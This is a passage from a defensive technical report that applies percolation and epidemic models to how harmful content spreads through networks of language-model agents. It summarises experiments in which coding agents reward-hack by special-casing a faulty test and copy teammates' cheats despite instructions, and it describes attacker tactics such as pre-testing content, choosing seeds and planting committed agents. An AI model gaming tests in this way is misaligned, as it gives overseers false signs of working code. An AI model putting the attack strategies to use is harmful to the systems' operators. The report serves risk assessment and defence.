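Testing can easily miss the problem. An operator who sends one piece of content over 50 links will see either no successes or about 45, and nine times out of ten will see none. Sending many different pieces is more informative than sending one piece many times. Even if 50 different pieces all fail, the chance that the next one works could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

### Agents that pass content to everyone or to no one

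An agent often writes a single report that all its neighbours read. As an extreme case, suppose a compromised agent in the same graph compromises all its neighbours with probability 0.3 and otherwise compromises none. Each link still has p = 0.3, so R is still 1.5.

If the links were independent, H = 0.7 + 0.3H⁵ would give H ≈ 0.80, and a random seed would start a large cascade with probability 1 − H⁶, or about 75%. With all-or-none senders, let x be the probability that a newly compromised agent leads to no large cascade. This happens if it sends nothing, or if it sends the content to its five other neighbours and none of them leads to a large cascade. So x = 0.7 + 0.3x⁵, the same equation as for H. But the seed now sends nothing with probability 0.7, so the chance of a large cascade is 0.3 × 75%, or about 22%.

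A large cascade reaches about 75% of the agents in both cases. Whether content reaches an agent depends on the agent's incoming links, which come from six different senders and are still independent.

Most systems will probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a compromised agent's report contains the harmful content with probability a, and each reader then adopts it with probability b, where ab = 0.3. The chance of a large cascade is then a × 75%, which is 37% if a is 0.5 and b is 0.6.

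All-or-none sending makes a dangerous system look safer in trials. Suppose an operator runs five trials, each time planting content in a random agent. If links transmit independently, at least one of the five trials will almost certainly produce a large cascade. With all-or-none senders, there is a 28% chance that none will, even though a cascade in the next trial could still reach three quarters of the system.

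Epidemiologists worked this out for diseases in which some people stay infectious longer than others. Newman had treated the spread of such a disease as exactly equivalent to bond percolation. In *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, Kenah and Robins showed that bond percolation gives the correct threshold, average outbreak size below it and epidemic size above it, but the wrong probability that a large epidemic occurs. In their counterexample, everyone has two contacts, and half the people infect both while the other half infect neither. An outbreak then stops at the first person 50% of the time, but bond percolation predicts 25%.

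The correct model has a separate arrow for each direction of each link. A person with a long infection tends to have many outgoing arrows, but the length of the infection doesn't affect the number of incoming ones. The chance of an epidemic and its size can then differ, as with the one-way links described earlier, because the chance depends on outgoing arrows and the size depends on incoming ones.

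Miller's *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population* proves that, for a given average p, an epidemic is most likely when everyone is equally infectious and least likely when each person infects either all of their contacts or none. In simulations on a random network of 100,000 nodes, the chance of an epidemic likewise depended on how much infectiousness varied, but its size did not. Reversing the direction of every transmission gives the corresponding result for susceptibility, where variation affects the size of an epidemic but not its chance. If 30% of agents accept the content from any compromised neighbour and 70% never accept it, a compromised seed still has a 75% chance of starting a large cascade, but the cascade reaches only 22% of the agents.

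These results require a large random graph with few short loops. They also require that an agent's tendency to pass content on is unrelated to both its tendency to accept content and its number of links. Among language-model agents, the two tendencies could easily be correlated, since a model that readily accepts a claim may also readily repeat it.

Short loops change the result because content can reach an agent by two routes that share a sender. Take three agents that all talk to one another, with p = 0.5. With independent links, the expected reach is 2.25 agents, because the third agent may still compromise a neighbour that the seed fails to compromise. With all-or-none senders, the seed compromises both neighbours or neither, and the expected reach is 2. Miller's *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks* (2008) credits Trapman with showing that, when everyone is equally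 susceptible, all-or-none infectiousness gives the lowest epidemic probability and the smallest epidemic size on any network, including those with many loops.

Correlation between transmissions can reduce or increase spread, depending on which transmissions are correlated. In *Disentangling epidemics and percolation*, Hiraoka and Saramäki (2026) simulated several kinds of correlation on a random network of 10,000 nodes, with p fixed at 0.4. Correlation among the transmissions leaving a node, or among those entering it, lowered the chance that each node became infected. Correlation between successive transmissions, where success on one link makes success on the next more likely, slightly raised it. A weakness shared by every agent creates an extreme form of this last kind. In all these simulations, correlation made almost no difference until it was fairly strong.

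### How often language models fail together

Most of the evidence on shared weaknesses comes from models' wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate or share an origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

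More recent tests show the same pattern in larger groups. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

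*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k models with average correlation φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. This gives 2.2 for the nine models, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

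For a cascade, the rate at which all the models fail together matters more than the correlation between pairs, and it can't be deduced from that correlation. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and any two of them fail independently. If all three are independent, they all fail together one time in eight. If the number of failures is instead always odd, with every such combination equally likely, they all fail together one time in four, and if it is always even, with the combinations again equally likely, they never all fail together.

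Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures the difference. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. That figure rests on only 17 problems, and some of the failures may come from errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would mark every model wrong.

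None of these studies tested whether harmful content that compromises one model also compromises another, and models that share a blind spot in mathematics may still differ in their vulnerability to injected instructions. *Mind Viruses* gives some reason for optimism, because two of the models it tested adopted an ideology to which two others were immune.

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) is closer to the question because it measured influence between agents, though with only three of them. The agents judged one another's answers, and each gradually adopted the reasoning styles that the others preferred. When all three used the same model, the leading eigenvalue of the influence matrix was 1.30 with different instructions and 1.50 with the same neutral instructions. So the preferences they shared through the model spread more strongly than those from their instructions. A group with three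 different models also scored 1.30. Liu's matrix counts each agent's influence on itself as 1, so the eigenvalue exceeds 1 whenever all the agents influence one another. It can therefore be used to compare how strongly preferences spread, but not to find a threshold for spread.

### What mixing models achieves

This example again uses the graph in which every agent has six neighbours, with the agents divided at random among several models in equal shares. Each piece of content has a 10% chance of working on each model, independently of the other models. If it works on an agent's model, p is 0.9 on every link into that agent, and otherwise p is 0. The seed can transmit the content regardless of which model it runs on.

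| Number of models | Chance of a large cascade | Usual share of agents it reaches | Chance of reaching more than half of all agents | Average share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | almost all | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 48% | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | 7% | 35% | 0.8% | 3% |

Using a second model makes a large cascade more likely, because either model may be vulnerable to the content. The average damage hardly changes, but the second model helps because the content then rarely reaches more than half of the system.

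With five models, content that works on only one of them can spread among only a fifth of the agents. R is then 0.9 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.9, which is too low for a large cascade, so a large cascade can happen only if at least two models are vulnerable at once. In general, content confined to one model dies out if the model's share of the agents is below 1/(pλ_B), which is 22% here.

This protection depends on the models' weaknesses being independent. Suppose 5% of harmful content works on every model, roughly the rate at which all the models failed together in the tests by Chen and Kohli. Then at least 5% of attempts reach almost every agent, however many models the operator adds.

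Choosing models from different developers may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same true or false claims. If the two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

In one set of tests, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the rate ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

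The same formula applies to harmful content. If 20% of it succeeds against each of two models and ρ is 0.36, 9.8% succeeds against both. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Replacing one model with another against which only 10% succeeds, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%. Switching to a more resistant model can therefore reduce the share that succeeds against both by more than switching to a less similar one.

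Spread also depends on which agents share a model. If each team runs on a single model, content that works on that model spreads through the team as if there were no other models. Content that works on only one model stops after a single step from the seed if no two linked agents share a model. Seven models are always enough to arrange this when each agent has six neighbours. Few operators would want to run seven, but a system whose workers communicate only with an orchestrator needs just two.

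Mixing models also helps an operator who has to quarantine one of them. Colour-avoiding percolation, a theory developed for communication networks, gives each node a colour that stands for its vulnerability, such as the software version of an internet router. Two nodes are colour-avoiding connected if, for every colour, they are joined by a path with no intermediate node of that colour, which may be a different path for each colour. *Color-avoiding percolation* (Krause, Danziger and Zlatić, 2016) calculates how large a group of such nodes a random network contains.

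Colours can stand for the models that agents run on. The colour-avoiding group consists of the agents that could still exchange messages if the operator barred any one model from relaying them. On the six-neighbour graph with two models in equal shares, about 96% of agents are in this group, according to the equations. If 85% of agents run on one model, the group disappears, because an agent in the other 15%, reached along a link, has on average only 0.75 further neighbours that are also in the 15%. Krause and colleagues find that the most common colours generally set the threshold and that rare ones have little effect. Adding a few agents on unusual models therefore does little while one model dominates.

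Links can also share vulnerabilities, for example when many channels use the same message-handling software. A fault in that software could make all of those channels transmit harmful content, even between agents on different models. *Bond and site color-avoiding percolation in scale free networks* (Kadović, Krause and colleagues, 2018) extends the theory to shared vulnerabilities in links.

### Attackers who adapt

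A 10% chance that content works applies to content drawn at random, but an attacker can keep trying. If each new piece of content has an independent 10% chance of working on a shared model, ten pieces give a 65% chance that at least one works, and 22 give 90%. An attacker with access to the same model can run these trials elsewhere and send only the piece that works. The relevant R in the first example is then 4.5 from the start.

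Choosing the seed can remove the protection that comes from all-or-none senders. In the example with p = 0.3, a random seed starts a large cascade 22% of the time, mostly because it usually sends nothing. If the attacker picks an agent that is certain to send the content to all its neighbours, the chance rises to 75%. Planting the content in ten random agents raises it to 92%. (An attacker may also prefer agents with many links.)

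Content can also change as it spreads. Suppose p is 0.15, so R is 0.75 and the content compromises an average of 4.6 agents before it dies out. If each of those agents has a 2% chance of rewriting the content into a version with p = 0.3, up to 9% of attempts produce the stronger version. Its R is 1.5, so a large cascade becomes possible, even though a calculation based on the original p would rule one out.

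No single percolation model with a fixed p can represent this process. Hiraoka and Saramäki state that any such model requires transmission to be independent of the outbreak's history, and that the evolution of a pathogen breaks this condition. Agents may also change in response to the content. Russo points out that an agent can react differently to the same connection after new messages or test results, without retraining. These changes could raise p, or lower it if, for instance, agents warn one another.

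### One calculation for each scenario

When attempts are correlated, an operator can list the circumstances that affect many links at once, calculate R in each, and report each value with the probability of that circumstance. In the first example, suppose that content that does not exploit the shared weakness has p = 0.15 instead of 0.

| Scenario | Probability | p | R | Chance of a large cascade | Share of agents it reaches |
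|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content exploits the weakness | 10% | 0.9 | 4.5 | almost 100% | almost all |
| It does not | 90% | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 | – |
| Calculation with the average p | – | 0.225 | 1.125 | 30% | 30% |

The average p implies a 30% chance of losing 30% of the agents, but the actual risk is a 10% chance of losing nearly all of them. An operator who relied on the average would prepare for a moderate cascade, which neither scenario produces, and would be unprepared for a near-total loss.

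In a system with several models, each scenario is a set of models on which the content works. For each scenario, the operator sets p to 0 in the link-to-link matrix J for every link into an agent on a resistant model, then recomputes the leading eigenvalue. Five models give 32 scenarios, and computing all of them takes almost no time. A simulation can also include these scenarios by drawing one first and then flipping a coin for each link. If senders are all-or-none, the simulation flips one coin for each agent instead. All-or-none senders and independent links have the same R, so the eigenvalue can't be used to tell them apart.

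Estimating the probability of each scenario is harder, since it requires testing many pieces of content on every model. If an attacker chooses the content, the probabilities are also much less informative, because the attacker will look for the worst scenario. The operator should then also report R for the most effective content found in testing, without averaging it with the failures. Even that figure can be too low, since an attacker may find more effective content.

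## Does each further compromised neighbour add an independent chance?

An agent often reads the work of several neighbours before it acts. In the coin-flip model, each compromised neighbour gives the content one more try, and no try affects the others. Let b be the chance that an agent adopts the content with no compromised neighbour at all. If each exposure succeeds with probability p, the chance of adoption after m exposures is

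1 − (1 − b)(1 − p)^m.

With b = 0 and p = 0.2, this gives 20% after one exposure, 36% after two and 49% after three.

The response function f(m,k) is the chance that an agent with k neighbours adopts the content when m of them already have. Under independence it depends only on m, so clean neighbours make no difference. Measured responses can depart from the formula in two ways. In a saturating response, the first exposure has most of the effect and later ones add less than the formula predicts. In a threshold response, one compromised neighbour has little effect but several together have a large one, and this kind of spread is called complex contagion. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes a generalised model that connects the two extremes. In this model, agents accumulate exposure over recent contacts and differ in how much they need before they adopt.

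Experiments on language-model agents have found both kinds of response.

### Coding agents that copy a cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents could honestly fail the test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code that passed it, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

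In most experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise. In this report's terms, a cheating agent is compromised, and each cheat in the record is an exposure.

One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition. The table compares the results for three OpenAI models with the independence formula's predictions. The rates with no cheat and one cheat determine b and p, which the formula uses to predict the rate with three cheats.

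| Model | No cheat in view | One cheat | Implied p | Three cheats, predicted | Three cheats, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 0.93 | over 99.9% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 0.85 | 99.7% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 0.49 | 89% | 68% |

We can't learn much from the luna figures, because one cheat already compromised almost every agent. For the other two models, later exposures added less than they would have if each were an independent chance. The shortfall is about 3 standard errors for gpt-4.1 and 2.5 for gpt-5.6-terra, treating the agents as separate trials and allowing for sampling error in all three rates.

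Agents that differ in susceptibility can produce the same pattern even if each exposure is independent. Suppose gpt-5.6-terra never cheats in 30% of cases, perhaps because of the problem it is working on, and that exposures are independent in the rest. Fitting b and p to the first two rates then predicts a rate of 69% for three cheats, almost exactly what Vaid observed. The implied p in the susceptible cases is 0.77 instead of 0.49. If susceptibility depends on the problem, all agents working on a problem that makes them susceptible will be susceptible at once, so the operator should calculate R for that scenario separately.

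### What else changes the response

Bond percolation assumes a base rate b of zero, but b was far from zero here. When working alone, 7% of luna agents cheated, but in teams with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could have copied anyone. The difference came from one sentence telling teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among single agents shown that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not shown it. When b is this high, new seeds keep appearing throughout the system, so stopping transmission would not stop the cheating.

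The response also depends on how the content is presented. Luna agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but only 68% of the time when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest neighbours can lower the response. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. So f depends on more than the number of compromised neighbours.

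Every OpenAI model tested and two small open models cheated more when they could see an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. From that sample, its true cheating rate could be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. The ranking of models may not carry over to other tasks. In a study by Hu and co-authors that Vaid cites, an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

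How long an agent stays compromised depends on its context. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. When the first problem's record was also empty, 32% cheated on the second. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record.

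### One planted cheater in a network of 256

Vaid also built 12 networks, some clustered and some random, each with 256 luna agents that had six neighbours apiece. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The other 191 worked on the problem for four rounds and saw their neighbours' previous code without labels. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and those with none cheated 2% of the time. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first of the four rounds to 30% in the last. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12%.

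The planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cheating. It had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191, yet 11% of agents cheated in the first round, so at least 8% must have cheated without seeing a cheating neighbour. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted them. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the record was empty. The networks therefore had many seeds, so they do not show how far a cascade from a single seed would reach. The spread also depended heavily on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

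The comparison of 44% with 2% is also weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with planted records. Vaid chose what those records contained, but in the networks, agents with cheating neighbours were more likely to be in places where something else also encouraged cheating.

In the model from *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026), each compromised member of a group adds the same amount to the rate of transmission, but that amount differs between groups. Pooling the groups produces a curve that misleadingly looks like a threshold, because most of the data at high exposure come from the groups where transmission is easiest.

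For example, suppose each exposure has an independent chance p of causing adoption, where p is 0.05 in resistant teams and 0.5 in susceptible ones. Suppose also that 90% of agents with one compromised neighbour are in resistant teams, and 90% of agents with three are in susceptible teams. The pooled adoption rates are then 9.5% for one exposure and 80% for three. If every agent had p = 0.095, three independent exposures would give only 26%, so an operator reading the logs would wrongly infer a strong threshold. If an experimenter instead assigned exposures at random to equal numbers of both kinds of team, the rates would be 27.5% and 51%. Three independent exposures at p = 0.275 would give 62%, so this result would look like saturation. To learn the shape of f, an operator should therefore assign exposures at random and, where possible, test each kind of agent and task separately.

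### Agents that count their contacts

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured f(m,k) directly for mistral:7b, a small open model. The prompt described a social-media user who tries to maximise engagement, showed a political post, and stated that m of the k peers the user follows support it. The model answered yes or no to resharing the post. They repeated the query 200 times for each pair of m and k, using 147 values of k up to 155. This took about two million queries for each of four posts.

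With 2 of 10 contacts sharing a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. With 20 of 100 sharing, the agent shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction of contacts is the same in both cases, so the response does not depend on the fraction alone. The contacts don't add independent chances either. If they did, the result for two contacts would put the chance per contact at no more than about 0.5%, and an agent with twenty sharing contacts would share at most 10% of the time, which is below the observed range.

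The number of contacts that had not shared also mattered. For the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", an agent with two contacts always shared after one of them had, and an agent with three contacts did so 82% of the time. An agent with ten contacts almost never shared, even after two of them had. Clean neighbours therefore diluted a compromised neighbour's influence, which cannot happen if each link has its own fixed p.

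An agent with 20 contacts needed about 6 or 7 of them to share before it was more likely than not to share too. With 50 contacts it needed 9 to 15, and with 152 it needed 12 to 18. Agents with more contacts therefore needed more sharers, but a smaller fraction of their contacts.

Other experiments have found thresholds when agents receive a tally of opinions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what percentage of their peers disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% disagreed, whereas ChatGPT-4o-mini changed its answer even when only a minority did.

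Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told agents how many of ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature. With Qwen2.5-3B, a plausible claim needed 3 expert peers or about 9 unreliable ones to reach a 50% chance of adoption. The agent's described personality had an even larger effect. Agents described as credulous adopted a claim after one peer had, while those described as hardened never did. A few words in the standing instructions can therefore replace a threshold response with adoption after a single exposure, or with immunity.

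The content of a neighbour's message may explain the difference from Vaid's results. A tally gives only social evidence, which grows with each endorsement. A working cheat also shows the agent how to pass the test, and a second copy adds little to that. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, offer some support. They showed models one peer's opposing answer and its explanation. On a scale from 0 for no effect to 1 for the largest possible shift, the peer's influence exceeded 0.5 in most pairings, so one exposure with an argument was often enough. This influence varied about twice as much with the receiving model as with the sending model. These studies used different models and tasks, which could also explain the contrast.

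### Why one seed can fail and many succeed

The eigenvalue criterion depends only on the response to a first compromised neighbour. Early in a cascade, a given neighbour has a small chance q of being compromised. An agent reached through one link has k − 1 other neighbours. The chance that exactly one of them is compromised is about (k − 1)q, while the chance that two are is about (k − 1)(k − 2)q²/2. With k = 6 and q = 0.001, these are 0.5% and 0.001%. The derivation of 1/λ_B keeps only terms proportional to q, so it omits the effects of two or more exposures.

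For a measured response, the branching ratio in a large random graph is therefore the average of (k − 1)f(1,k) over links, where the agent at the end of the link has k neighbours. For a particular graph, the operator can put f(1,k) into the link-to-link matrix J for each link into an agent with k neighbours. R < 1 then means that spread from a single random seed dies out, but it doesn't rule out a cascade from many seeds.

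Take a large random graph in which every agent has six neighbours, and suppose an agent adopts the content if and only if at least two neighbours have. Then f(1,6) = 0 and R = 0. A single seed compromises nobody. Now compromise a random fraction s of the agents from outside. The chance q that a neighbour ends up compromised satisfies

q = s + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − q)⁵ − 5q(1 − q)⁴],

where the square bracket is the chance that at least two of the neighbour's other five neighbours are compromised. The cascade stops at the smallest solution. As s rises, that solution grows slowly until s reaches about 2.9%, where it disappears and the only remaining solution is q = 1. Among 10,000 agents, 200 random seeds lead to about 300 compromised agents in total, but 400 seeds lead to nearly all 10,000.

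Independent exposures below the threshold have no such tipping point. With the same graph and p = 0.1, R is 0.5 and each seed leads to at most 2.2 compromised agents on average, including itself, so 400 seeds lead to at most 880 on average.

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) found the same effect of seed numbers in a simulation of firms. When firms needed two neighbours to have adopted a digital technology before adopting it themselves, adoption could not spread from a single firm, because no other firm had two such neighbours, but it could spread from a large enough group.

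### Tipping points among 1,000 agents

Baumann and Starnini tested this with full simulations of 1,000 language-model agents, starting each cascade from random seeds. The simulation asked an agent again whenever more of its contacts had shared, and an agent that shared never stopped. Each answer was independent of earlier ones, so the chance that an agent had shared by the time m contacts had was

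F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(m,k)).

For example, if f(1,k), f(2,k) and f(3,k) are 2%, 10% and 50%, F(3,k) is 56%. They put F into message-passing equations like the one for q above, with one term for each number of contacts.

On a sparse random graph with mean degree 2, R was 0.79 for the post about guns and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the other three. All four values were below 1, so a vanishing fraction of seeds could not start a cascade. The table gives the fraction of random seeds at which, according to the equations, half of the agents end up sharing.

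| Post | Random graph, mean degree 2 | Random graph, mean degree 5 | Scale-free graph, mean degree about 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration must be stopped | not reached by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

On the sparse graph, 16 seeds were enough for the post about guns to jump to about 73% of the agents, even though R was below 1. The other three posts grew smoothly there. All four posts had clear tipping points on the denser graph and the scale-free graph.

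The first row also shows that extra links can reduce spread, which never happens in bond percolation. Raising the mean degree from 2 to 5 more than tripled the number of seeds needed for the post about guns, because agents with more contacts were harder to persuade with one sharer. If clean neighbours dilute the effect of compromised ones, estimates of spread from a graph with missing links can be too high as well as too low.

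Ignoring the number of contacts, k, made the predictions much worse. Baumann and Starnini tested this by averaging the response over all values of k and using only the fraction of contacts sharing. The predicted final share was then wrong by an average of 14 percentage points over the twelve combinations of post and graph, and by 15 to 36 points on the scale-free graph. In that graph, agents with at least ten contacts make up 11% of the population but had 94% of the weight in the average. Those agents respond to a smaller fraction of sharers, so the calculation predicted a cascade when 1% of agents or fewer were seeded, while the real tipping points were between 4% and 13%. Weighting the response by how often links lead to agents with each number of contacts reduced the average error to about 8 points.

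The error was not always in the same direction. For the post about guns on the sparse graph, the average response failed to predict a cascade that occurred, underestimating its size by up to 50 points. A response measured in one large group was even less accurate in most cases. It predicted a cascade on every graph from 0.5% of seeds when read as a fraction of contacts, but almost no spread when read as a number of contacts.

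The measured f(m,k) closely reproduced the full simulations, although two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. A close match was expected because the agents had no memory and the prompt contained only the post, m and k. Agents that remember earlier messages or read their neighbours' arguments would need a more detailed response function. The results come from one small model with one prompt.

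### A safe value of p for several exposures

For a saturating response, an operator can use the p measured from one exposure, because the independent model then overestimates the effect of later exposures. For a threshold response, that p is too low for a safe estimate when there are many seeds. The operator can instead calculate, for each m and k, the p that would give the measured F(m,k) if exposures were independent, and use the largest. With b = 0, this p is 1 − (1 − F(m,k))^(1/m).

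Suppose every agent has three neighbours, and its cumulative chance of adoption is 2%, 12% and 56% after one, two and three of them are compromised. The equivalent values of p are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.24. With λ_B = 2, R is 0.04 using the first value of p and 0.48 using the largest. Both are below 1, but only the R calculated from the largest p rules out tipping. If agents decide independently given the number of compromised neighbours, each seed then accounts for at most 2.4 compromised agents on average, however many seeds there are.

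Using the largest p can be too cautious to help. If two compromised neighbours together always succeed but one alone never does, the largest p is 1. The operator then has to calculate the tipping point from the full response or estimate it by simulation.

### Committed minorities

An attacker may also control agents that keep repeating the content regardless of what other agents say. The critical mass is the smallest fraction of such committed agents that can overturn what the rest of the group has agreed on. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measured it in the naming game, in which pairs of linked agents score points if they choose the same word. The agents remember their last five interactions. To simulate 10,000 agents, the study used choice probabilities extracted from four language models instead of querying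 the models for each choice.

All the ordinary agents began with a full memory of agreeing on one word, while the committed agents always chose the other. The critical mass was the fraction of committed agents at which the population switched in half of the runs. The table gives medians over four models, eleven pairs of words and both directions of change.

| Committed agents occupy | Network with large hubs | Network with nearly equal degrees |
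|---|---|---|
| The best-connected positions | 3% | 6% |
| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| The least-connected positions | 35% | 15% |

The differences in the first column largely disappear if we count conversations instead of agents. Each link was equally likely to carry the next interaction, so an agent with ten times as many links spoke ten times as often. On the network with large hubs, the best-connected 2.5% of agents average 55 links each, compared with 8.6 for all agents, so they are the speaker about 16% of the time. A random 16% of agents also speak 16% of the time, and the least-connected 35%, with about four links each, speak roughly 17% of the time. On the other network, the figure is about 13% for all three placements. An attacker therefore seems to need a certain share of the conversations, and can get it with fewer agents by compromising hubs.

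Results varied widely around these medians. With random placement on the network with large hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the word a population normally prefers was 15% for GPT-4o and 37% for QwQ-32B. In 15 conditions, all with Llama 3.1 70B, the population abandoned the established word without any committed agents. In seven others, with committed agents in the least-connected positions, the population switched only if every agent was committed.

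The share of committed agents needed also depends on the starting word and the target. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found one pair of words for which committed agents making up 3% of a DeepSeek population could move it in one direction, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Attackers could sometimes avoid a hard change by going through an intermediate word, but fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change.

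Removing the committed agents after a belief has spread may not restore the original state. Banerjee and Moghaddas let agents abandon a belief as well as adopt it, then raised the fraction of committed agents in a group of 30 and lowered it to zero. Once the group had reached consensus, every agent kept the belief even when no committed agents remained. The gap between the fraction needed to establish a belief and the fraction needed to maintain it was widest for the least plausible claims. An operator who waits until a belief has spread through a system may therefore have to clean most of its agents, not only the ones that started the spread.

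## How do dense teams of agents shift the threshold?

In a dense team, many transmissions reach agents that are already compromised. The equations of Karrer and colleagues count these as new compromises, so the estimated threshold, 1/λ_B, is lower than the true one.

If every agent has k neighbours, λ_B is k − 1 for both a random graph and a set of overlapping teams, so it does not account for this waste.

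### Agents that each belong to two teams

*Random graphs with clustering* (Newman, 2009) shows how to solve percolation exactly on graphs with many triangles. Its model joins agents at random through both single links and whole triangles. Content can go round a triangle, but the way triangles and single links connect to each other is still locally tree-like.

Suppose every agent belongs to two teams of three, all members of a team talk to each other, and teams are otherwise joined at random. Each agent has four neighbours, so λ_B is 3 and the bound is 0.333.

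To find the true threshold, we can count team by team. Content enters a team through one compromised member. It reaches a given teammate directly with probability p. If that attempt fails, the content may still arrive through the third member, with probability p². The total chance is

p + (1 − p)p² = p + p² − p³.

Each of the two teammates, if compromised, carries the content into one further team, so the branching ratio from team to team is 2(p + p² − p³). It reaches 1 at p ≈ 0.403.

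(Newman's printed equation for triangles contains 1 − φ² where the derivation gives (1 − φ)², with φ standing for p. The printed version would put this threshold at about 0.31, below the lower bound.)

When p is between 0.333 and 0.403, a large cascade is possible in the random graph with four neighbours per agent but not in the teams. At p = 0.38, such a cascade reaches 42% of the agents in the random graph. The teams also limit the damage below both thresholds. At p = 0.3, a seed leads to 13 compromised agents on average in the random graph, as calculated earlier, and 6.3 in the teams. The difference shrinks well above both thresholds. At p = 0.5, a cascade reaches 85% of the agents in the random graph and 75% in the teams.

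The same method works for larger teams if we replace p + p² − p³ with the chance that content gets from one member to another by any route inside the team. The last row of the table shows a different arrangement, in which each agent belongs to one team of eight and has one link to a random agent outside the team. Its threshold follows from a formula in Gleeson, Melnik and Hackett (2009), *How clustering affects the bond percolation threshold in complex networks*.

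| Arrangement | Neighbours per agent | 1/λ_B | Threshold | 1/λ_B as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams of three | 4 | 0.333 | 0.403 | 83% |
| Two teams of four | 6 | 0.200 | 0.238 | 84% |
| Two teams of eight | 14 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 90% |
| One team of eight and one outside link | 8 | 0.143 | 0.234 | 61% |

Larger teams don't necessarily make the bound less accurate. The bound is least accurate when content must compromise much of a team before it can leave, because many attempts then reach agents that are already compromised. When each agent has only one link outside its team of eight, for example, the content must compromise about 4.3 of the other seven members before it can be expected to get out. When each agent instead belongs to two teams of eight, the threshold is the point at which one compromised member leads on average to one more in the same team. With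 so few of the eight compromised, content seldom reaches the same agent twice.

### Teams joined by single links

The gap is largest when teams have hardly any outside links. Suppose 100 teams of eight agents form a ring. Each agent talks to all its teammates, and in each team one member is linked to the next team and another to the previous one.

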